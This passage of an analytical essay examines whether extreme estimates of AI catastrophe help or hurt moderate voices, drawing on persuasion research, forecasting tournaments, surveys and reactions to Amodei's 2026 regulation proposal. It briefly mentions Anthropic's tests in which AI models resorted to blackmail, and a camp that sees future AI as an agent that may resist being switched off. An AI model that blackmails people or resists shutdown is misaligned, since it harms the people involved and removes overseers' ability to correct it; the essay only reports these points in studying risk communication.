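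Another commenter pointed out that the two were talking past each other, since somebody can hold extreme beliefs and pursue moderate strategies. This matters for flank effects because listeners may judge how extreme someone is by either beliefs or strategies. Christiano, for instance, has a moderate estimate but wants developers to halt part of their research. An engineer who privately puts the risk at 60 percent might work every day on small improvements to a company's testing. A minister who met them both would see the engineer as the more moderate of the two.

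If the public cares more about what a group demands and does than about the estimate its members give, the engineer would be the moderate who benefits from a radical flank. Simpson and colleagues' results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because even the flank's demands had little effect in their study.

### How opponents received Amodei's plan

A real case began in September 2026, when Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a less sweeping law. The law would require AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model could help build the next one, and let the government block unsafe training or releases. Amodei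 rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Opponents of AI regulation might have welcomed this plan's restraint, even while disputing its details, if the ban had made it look moderate. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, instead called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that he objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. Terry's (2026) post for the conservative magazine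 *National Review*, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Sacks's position had barely changed since before the ban bill existed. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*). In September he said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

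One statement by Sacks does look like a softening. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The ban was public by then, so this could be read as a flank effect. But his condition concerned which companies the bill would cover, the same complaint he made in November, and he didn't mention the ban as a comparison.

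The people who did treat Amodei's plan as moderate wanted more, and they saw its moderation as a fault. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported several of the principles but called the plan "not far enough". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on several points but considers even Anthropic's idea of the best safety practice "woefully inadequate".

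So the plan looked timid from one side and self-serving from the other, and a radical flank can do little about a charge of self-interest. Comparing the plan with a ban can show that it asks for less, but not that Amodei's motives are honest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei's September essay on similar grounds, although he favours regulation. He objected to letting the AI industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

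The better defence against that charge is evidence about motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to big AI companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, so 10 percent may now be an ordinary view among researchers, whether or not there is a radical flank.

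None of this refutes the positive flank effect, because Sacks might have been harsher if Sanders and Casar had never proposed a ban. His public words may also differ from his private judgment, since an opponent who finds a plan reasonable still has an incentive to call it a power grab.

Other things also changed between August and November. Amodei's proposals grew. In June he mainly asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and by November he also wanted a waiting period. The November plan may not count as moderate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, describes parts of it as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a company from training a model at all. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the White House already opposed slowing AI down in September, and Curi (2026)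 reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October politicians were tired of AI executives whatever they proposed.

Sacks is also unlikely to show the effect because he has a public position to defend. Simpson and colleagues found an average shift of 0.14 standard deviations among people with no such position, and reliably detecting a shift that small takes about 800 people in each of two groups. Legislators who had no view on AI regulation in August would be more informative, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so any change in the legislators' views could just as easily reflect the election as the ban.

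## Credibility: when an extreme estimate is discounted

When Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, he was questioning Amodei's motives more than the plan. Listeners can treat an estimate the same way. Somebody who hears "95 percent" may decide that the speaker is a crank or wants to sell a book, and give the number little weight. This source discounting limits the influence of a high estimate, although even numbers that people find absurd can still anchor them a little. If the distrust extends to everybody who warns about AI, it also reduces the credibility of the person who says 10 percent.

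### How far a message can depart from the listener's view

Social judgment theory, associated with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, treats an opinion as a range of positions instead of a single point. A person's latitude of acceptance covers the positions they find acceptable, their latitude of rejection covers those they find objectionable, and their latitude of noncommitment covers those they have no strong view on. Someone whose best guess for AI catastrophe is 5 percent might accept anything from 1 to 15 percent, have no strong view on estimates from there to 40 percent, and reject everything higher.

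According to *Social Judgment Theory*, a summary from the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, a message changes attitudes more the further it is from the listener's own view, as long as it stays out of the latitude of rejection. A message inside that latitude may push the listener away from the speaker's position, which is called a boomerang effect. The textbook therefore advises persuaders to aim for the edge of what the audience accepts or has no view on. For the listener just described, "40 percent" should be more persuasive than 10 or 95.

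The theory also predicts that a high estimate will affect some people more than others. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a conception of the self is central to the theory, and people whose sense of self is tied to an issue usually reject a wider range of positions. An engineer who has spent a career building AI should therefore reject more estimates than someone who reads about it occasionally.

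Early experiments, reviewed in Nemecek's *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (1985), gave conflicting results on whether a message persuades more or less as it gets further from the audience's own view. Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that people changed their opinions most when a message differed moderately from their own view, and little when it was very close to it or very far from it. In 1960 Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them. The more the friend seemed to disagree, the more the students changed their minds, with no sign of a limit.

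Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, proposed that the difference lay in how much people trusted the source. They assumed that disagreement is uncomfortable. Readers can't argue with a printed message, so they can relieve the discomfort only by changing their minds or thinking less of the writer. If the writer is a friend, who is hard to dismiss, readers are left with changing their minds. A writer of middling credibility is easier to dismiss, and becomes easier still to dismiss as the claim gets stranger.

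Their experiment varied the source's credibility and the message's distance separately. In Nemecek's account, a highly credible source changed opinions more at a moderate distance than at a small one, and was not significantly less effective at a large distance. A moderately credible source changed opinions most at a moderate distance and less at a large one.

Bochner and Insko suspected that the messages in that experiment had not been extreme enough to discredit a trusted source. In 1966 they gave people recommendations ranging from eight hours of sleep a night to none. They expected even the highly credible source to become less persuasive at some point, but its influence showed a significant linear increase as the recommendations became more extreme. Its influence dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but the drop was not statistically significant.

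If these results carry over to AI, an estimate of 95 percent should shift people's views more than one of 50 percent when they trust the speaker a great deal, and less when they trust the speaker only somewhat. Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, could probably name a higher figure than Yudkowsky before the same audience discounted it. However, people have no experience of superintelligence comparable to their experience of needing sleep, so they may find it harder to recognise an AI estimate as ridiculous and rely even more on what they think of the speaker.

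### What listeners expected the speaker to say

Distance from the listener's own view is easy to confuse with distance from what the listener expected to hear. Nemecek writes the two as

*D* = *m* − *a*

*D\** = *m* − *e*

where *m* is the position in the message, *a* is the listener's own initial position and *e* is the position the listener expected from that speaker. Suppose a listener at 5 percent hears "95 percent" from Yudkowsky, having expected exactly that. *D* is 90 points and *D\** is zero. If LeCun, from whom the listener expected something near zero, said "20 percent", *D* would be only 15, but *D\** would be about 20.

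Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that speakers are more persuasive when they take a surprising position. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams attributed arguments about the powers of law enforcement to a convicted mobster or a prosecutor. People found each man more credible, and changed their opinions more, when he argued against his own interests. When both argued for giving the authorities more power, the mobster was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

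Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two biases that can lead a listener to expect a particular message. The listener may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts, or a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker is unwilling to say what they know. In their 1978 experiment, participants read the same speech by a mayoral candidate about a company's waste disposal, with different accounts of the candidate's past and of the audience. The speech was more persuasive when these accounts had led participants to expect the opposite position.

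This helps to explain why Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" attracted so much attention. People expect employees to defend their company's product, so a warning from inside Anthropic is surprising in a way that a higher number from Yudkowsky is not. On this account, Hubinger is credible because of where he works, and he would still be credible if nobody had ever said 95 percent. But Sacks expects AI companies to exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors, and a listener who expects the same would take Hubinger's warning as confirmation.

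In a study of statements about Watergate, Eagly and Chaiken found that extremely unexpected statements were somewhat less persuasive. They suggested that people start to doubt whether the speaker really said or meant them.

Surprise can't explain the whole effect of distance. In a study of 183 students, Nemecek varied how far a position was from their own view and how far it was from what they expected, holding one constant while changing the other. Distance from the students' own view still had an effect.

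### Giving a distant estimate less weight

Research on advice-taking puts a number on discounting. Typically, people make an estimate, see somebody else's, and then revise their own. The weight of the advice is the share of the gap that they close:

Weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. People usually trust their own first estimate more than advice, and they tend to give advice less weight the further it is from that estimate.

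A listener who gives an extreme estimate less weight than a moderate one may still change their own estimate more in response to it, because the weight applies to a larger gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's.

| Estimate the listener hears | Weight | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.4 | 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.1 | 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 14 percent |
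| 95 percent | 0.02 | 5 + 0.02 × 90 = 6.8 percent |

In the middle row, the listener gives the 95 percent estimate only a quarter of the weight of the 20 percent one but moves further, because 95 percent is six times as far from the listener's starting estimate. The higher estimate would have less effect only if its weight were below a sixth of 0.4, or about 0.067. Somebody can therefore consider Yudkowsky wildly overconfident and still change their own estimate more in response to his than to a moderate's. A boomerang effect would require a negative weight. At −0.02, the listener would drop from 5 to 3.2 percent.

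The arithmetic also depends on the listener's starting estimate. For someone who starts at 50 percent, an estimate of 95 percent is only 45 points away, and an estimate of 20 percent is a reason to worry less.

### A receptive audience at Harvard

Two studies from 2026 measured how people responded to alarming claims about AI. In one, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's co-author and one of the best-known advocates of extreme concern, made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

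About 180 people came to the talk. Of these, 129 answered the questionnaire beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and the researchers could match both answers for 89. Respondents chose one of seven bands, from "under 5 percent" to "above 95 percent". Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the middle of each band, and the mean rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band.

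The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing before.) The groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers did not move more just because they had more room to rise. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

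The fall among experts is much weaker evidence. The experts were self-described, and the whole drop comes from two people who each moved by about 20 points, roughly one band in the middle of the scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the counterarguments more convincing, such as that language models may be better able to interpret human values because they learned from human writing. Experts had probably also heard most of Soares's arguments before.

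If the audience took Soares to be claiming about 95 percent, the average listener moved 6.4 of the 44.5 points toward his estimate, giving it a weight of about 0.14. For newcomers, the weight would be roughly 0.27. These are substantial weights for a talk based on a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People's starting estimates did not significantly predict whether they moved, so the data show no sign that those furthest from Soares discounted him more. However, a moderate effect of distance would be hard to detect with 89 people and such broad bands.

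The event is also weak evidence about listeners who start at 5 percent. The audience chose to attend a talk with a provocative title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50 percent, so for most of them near-certain catastrophe may not have been in the latitude of rejection. The event had no comparison group that heard a milder speaker or no speaker. People answering the same question straight after a persuasive talk may also feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

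Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If some of them left because they found the talk absurd, the results omit people who discounted it. Soares also had an interest in the outcome, because he gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.

### Readers of alarming articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a New York University study of people with no background in computer science. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI.

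The packet excerpted an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Of the 100 people who read it, 97 passed a comprehension test and stayed in the analysis. Other participants, assigned at random, read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

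The table gives average answers on five-point scales. The last column has the range across the four neutral packets.

| Outcome | "Doomsday" readers, before and after | Change | Change among neutral readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | 2.25 → 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 → 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 → 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

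Hou and colleagues assessed the changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Among the "Doomsday" readers, the results for AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The results for safety testing were 37 times more likely. The result on losing control was inconclusive, and views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed the same overall.

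The third row looks like a boomerang effect, since people who had read about AI escaping control agreed slightly less that it might happen. But the questions on this topic changed between the two surveys. One later question asked whether humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI, which is harder to accept than an earlier question about AI influencing opinions. Agreement fell in every group but fell least among the "Doomsday" readers, so they ended up more worried compared with the others. That comparison is rough, because Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the "Doomsday" group. The safety-testing questions also changed, so the result on society is the most secure, because its question stayed the same.

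These readers clearly did not dismiss the warnings. But the warnings came from respectable sources, and the experiment did not vary how extreme they were or who made them. Hou and colleagues also did not measure trust in the writers or ask readers how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The study is therefore good evidence that one reading session can make people more pessimistic about AI, but it does not show whether they would believe someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent.

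The change in opinion about safety testing could also hurt moderates. Compulsory testing is one of their main proposals, and the packet left readers thinking that testing can achieve less. A person can expect little from testing and still want it required by law, but an advocate would have to overcome that doubt.

### Whether distrust spreads to moderates

Neither study included a moderate speaker, so neither tested how discounting an extreme speaker affects trust in a moderate one, which matters most for the 10 percent estimate. A listener who decides that Yudkowsky is not credible may trust Hubinger more by comparison, or may treat both as the same kind of alarmist.

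The reason for the distrust should matter. If the listener suspects a knowledge bias, thinking that people who worry about AI have spent too long talking to one another, that suspicion applies to Hubinger as well. Suppose the listener used to give moderate estimates a weight of 0.4 and now gives them 0.2. Hearing "20 percent" will then raise their estimate from 5 percent to 8 instead of 11. If the listener thinks only that Yudkowsky wants to sell books, that suspicion doesn't apply to Hubinger, though the listener may have a different one about his employer.

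The evidence on this comes from other movements. The climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues found a trace of guilt by association, but other effects outweighed it and the moderate group gained support overall. In the larger French experiment, extreme protests reduced support for the climate movement. Both experiments concerned activists' actions, so their findings may not apply to people who make implausible forecasts.

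The evidence from the AI debate is only anecdotal. When Jensen Huang attacked extinction predictions, he named Hinton, whose public estimate is 10 to 20 percent. That could be because Huang lumps all warnings together, but it could equally be because Hinton is famous. An experiment could test whether listeners lump warnings together by having some people hear a moderate speaker alone and others hear the same speaker after an extreme one, then asking both groups how much they trust the moderate.

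### The case for speaking with conviction

Soares argued in 2025, while promoting the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, that people who worry about AI lose more credibility by softening their views than by stating them. He says listeners are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone teaches them to find the idea shameful. He thinks the idea gets a better hearing when the speaker treats it as a serious concern and points out that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share it.

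Soares also thinks that mild proposals can make a warning look insincere. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. He argues that someone who truly expected everyone to die would hardly respond by requesting an annual report, and that politicians notice the mismatch. They took the bill for an attempt by established companies to burden their rivals. His view is the opposite of the claim that moderate policies benefit from sounding moderate.

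One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

His other evidence is more personal. At a dinner with an elected official, the guests mentioned only risks such as AI helping Iran to produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a greater worry. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

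This is a selective sample, as Soares partly acknowledges. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment publicly, and people who found the book ridiculous had little reason to endorse it. One critic pointed out that such stories show which worries officials already have, not how best to express them. Another agreed that confidence helps but thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who don't find it obvious. Social judgment theory would predict the same, because confidence alone doesn't bring a claim within the range a listener will consider.

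Speakers can also show conviction without giving a high estimate. Soares complains that people who know the debate well focus so much on whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that they sound unsure to officials, although they agree that racing to build superintelligence is reckless. He wants them to begin with what they agree on and to state the position they actually hold, even if it differs from his. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent could follow this advice by saying plainly that a one-in-ten chance is intolerable.

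If Soares is right, a moderate gains credibility by being direct, whether or not anyone else has said 95 percent. The Harvard results fit his view but can't show whether he is right, because nobody there heard a hesitant version of the same talk.

### Rewarding inflated numbers

Discounting may also change which numbers people are willing to state. One participant in an online discussion put the risk from AI this century at around 5 percent. They reached this figure by deferring "at a discount" to people with high estimates, because they found those people's arguments persuasive but worried about social pressure in the community that produced those estimates. They then noticed that if listeners routinely mark estimates down, people who want listeners to reach the right answer have a reason to state higher ones.

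Suppose a speaker believes the risk is 20 percent and wants a listener who starts at 5 to believe the same. If the listener gives every estimate a weight of 0.4, saying "20" raises the listener only to 11. To bring them to 20, the speaker has to say

5 + (20 − 5) ÷ 0.4 = 42.5 percent

If listeners notice the inflation and halve the weight to 0.2, the speaker must say 80. Below a weight of about 0.16, even "100 percent" would not be enough. An honest moderate who still says "20" moves the listener only to 8. Inflated estimates could therefore damage moderates even if no one consciously associates the two.

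The incentive to exaggerate weakens if listeners give distant numbers less weight, as advice-taking research suggests they do. With the weights in the earlier table, an honest "20 percent" brings the listener to 11 percent, while "95 percent" at a weight of 0.02 brings them only to 6.8 percent. Exaggeration still works on listeners who discount everyone about equally, but it backfires with those who stop listening to anyone who sounds extreme. It is unknown which kind of listener is more common.

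Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that people inflate their estimates, and one person replied that the incentive could exist but did not seem to be influencing anyone. People such as Yudkowsky appear to believe their numbers. There is also pressure toward moderate estimates, since Yudkowsky accuses others of choosing figures that sound reasonable to their friends.

Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 percent is already discounted for other people's views, down from his original figure of more than 50 percent. If a listener at 5 percent gives Hinton's estimate a weight of 0.4, hearing "15 percent" would move them to 9 percent, while hearing the original figure would move them to at least 23 percent. Anyone who discounts the lower number without knowing how Hinton arrived at it is discounting his opinion a second time.

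## Arbitrariness: when conflicting numbers make every number doubtful

Arbitrariness is the conclusion that the numbers carry no information, whoever gives them. A listener might hear 95 percent from Yudkowsky, 10 percent from Hubinger and below 0.01 percent from LeCun, and reason that if well-informed people can differ by a factor of almost 10,000, nobody knows the answer and all three made their numbers up. This differs from discounting Yudkowsky's estimate because of doubts about Yudkowsky himself.

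The difference matters to moderates. Suppose both listeners start at 3 percent. The first may still give Hubinger's estimate a weight of 0.4 and move to 5.8 percent. The second gives every estimate a weight of zero and stays at 3 percent, regardless of Hubinger's reputation or his job at Anthropic. Yudkowsky's estimate has then reduced Hubinger's influence on the second listener, even if that listener never thinks of the two men as allies, and LeCun's estimate has reduced it just as much.

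Listeners may misjudge whether the estimates are arbitrary. People can hold arbitrary numbers without noticing, and researchers know more about that than about what happens when people do notice.

### Consistent comparisons, arbitrary levels

The behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that a set of numbers can look well considered and still depend on an arbitrary starting number. They presented business students with six products, including a cordless keyboard and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. The answers determined real purchases, so the students had a reason to take them seriously.

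Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The random digits set the general level of a student's prices, but the student still ranked the products by real preference. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would listen to it again, one group for 10 cents and the other for 50 cents. They then named the payment they would want for hearing it for different lengths of time. Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40.

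Later experiments make the effect look less dependable. Bergman and colleagues (2010) repeated the product experiment and found the effect again, though weaker among people who scored higher on an intelligence test. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

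If people estimate p(doom) the way they valued the keyboard, someone could consistently rate AI as more dangerous than asteroids, and extinction by 2100 as more likely than extinction by 2030, even though the level of all these estimates depended on the first figure they saw. Their consistency would be poor evidence that they had a considered probability. But it would make changes in their estimates informative. Someone who goes from 5 percent to 15 has become more worried, even if the 5 was arbitrary.

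AI Impacts asks researchers nearly identical questions in every survey. It reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016 and the same on most versions of the question in 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Researchers may have held a steady view for seven years, or they may write "5 percent" to mean "small but not negligible".

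### The same people in two formats

The best evidence that p(doom) depends on how people are asked for it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to a summary Williams co-wrote with the institute, the participants included 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of short-term prediction) and 80 experts. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and US.

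The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer ÷ second |
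|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5 percent | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die), while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that took the first estimate literally would spend far more on prevention than one that took the second literally.

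The survey can't show which change mattered, because the institute changed several things at once. People answered in odds instead of percentages, they had just read about very rare events, and they were answering for a second time. Separating these causes would take at least four randomly assigned groups, answering in either percentages or odds, with or without examples. The effect might also depend on the examples chosen. Somebody who has just read about coin flips, dice and a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident might answer quite differently from somebody who has read about lightning.

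Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They apparently meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", and the probability they gave came from the list. Karger isn't sure how to interpret their answers.

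### Does "5 percent" mean "very unlikely"?

The graduates surveyed may have had a single opinion, that extinction is extremely unlikely but possible, and expressed it in whatever numbers seemed natural in the format they were given. Most everyday percentages lie between 1 and 99, so 2 percent already sounds tiny. People usually hear odds for things like lotteries and lightning, and by comparison the same probability sounds alarmingly high as "1 in 50".

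Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a *New York Times* journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then, by Karger's account, put the chance at about 15 percent. A listener who heard only the number would have placed her in the middle of the moderate camp, or above Hubinger.

AI Impacts argues that this can't explain its own results. A researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10 or 50, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a minuscule probability. If thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower figures, but theirs are similar or slightly higher. AI Impacts also points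 out that only one survey has found the drop, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

The first of these replies misses part of the objection. The critics are arguing more that a percentage scale makes 5 feel like the right size for "very unlikely" than that people round up. The point about higher answers is stronger, since someone who writes 50 percent presumably doesn't mean "almost impossible". So the format is a more serious problem for an estimate of 2 or 5 percent than for one of 95 percent, and within the moderate range it affects the lower end most.

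In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But if the odds format lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of 1,000, the tournament's 3 percent estimate for AI extinction would still fall to about 1 in 33,000.

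Researchers can test which format is more accurate, at least for events with a known frequency. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure for stings of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, and here the comparison raised the estimate instead of lowering it. But if comparisons reliably improve people's answers about stings and bicycle accidents, that would be some reason to trust them on extinction.

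The wording of a question can also affect how plausible the danger seems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He thought that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that about 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and that even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that sceptics didn't quit and leave the worried to answer, but it doesn't show whether the question itself made 5 percent seem a sensible answer.

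### Experts who argued for months and still disagreed

If p(doom) estimates were mostly noise, people who exchanged evidence should converge, or at least change their answers substantially. The tournament paid participants for persuading one another and for predicting accurately, but few of them changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

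The median AI expert initially put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 percent. By the end, the medians were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change, since news during those months may have changed the experts' minds.

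Individual estimates vary even more than the medians. A chart in the blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A listener who saw that chart could understandably conclude that the experts were guessing.

Results from the first few years haven't settled who is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer by mid-2025, on near-term matters such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters also both underestimated how fast AI would progress. That may be a reason to raise their risk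 estimates, but faster progress doesn't by itself make AI more likely to kill everyone. Among the experts, those who were more accurate about the near term did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

The record shows that these groups know something about the next few years, but it is too early to tell whether either knows anything about 2100.

In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people from two sides of the debate. One side put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the other put it at 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely changed. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute. The best one they found could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

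Yet the two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers would lead a reader to expect. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 percent. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30. Much of the 250-fold disagreement was about when, and how completely, things would go wrong. Each group could explain the view of the world behind its number, though a listener who heard only "25" and "0.1" would think one of them was making things up. However, the participants were few and were chosen because they disagreed, and forecasts a thousand years out may be the least reliable of all.

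Field found similar camps in a 2025 report on 111 people who work on or study AI. One camp saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may resist. People in the first camp also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated and to want advanced AI sooner.

People more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about safety. The correlations are modest, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

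Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the tournament's. Experts' estimates seem hard to move, which one would not expect if they were picking numbers at random.

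### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Some critics accept that experts hold their views firmly but still argue that governments should ignore the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One basis for a probability estimate is past frequency. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers. Human extinction by AI has no such reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no guide to losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another basis is a reliable model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have counted thousands of small impacts and can calculate how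 rare large ones are. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

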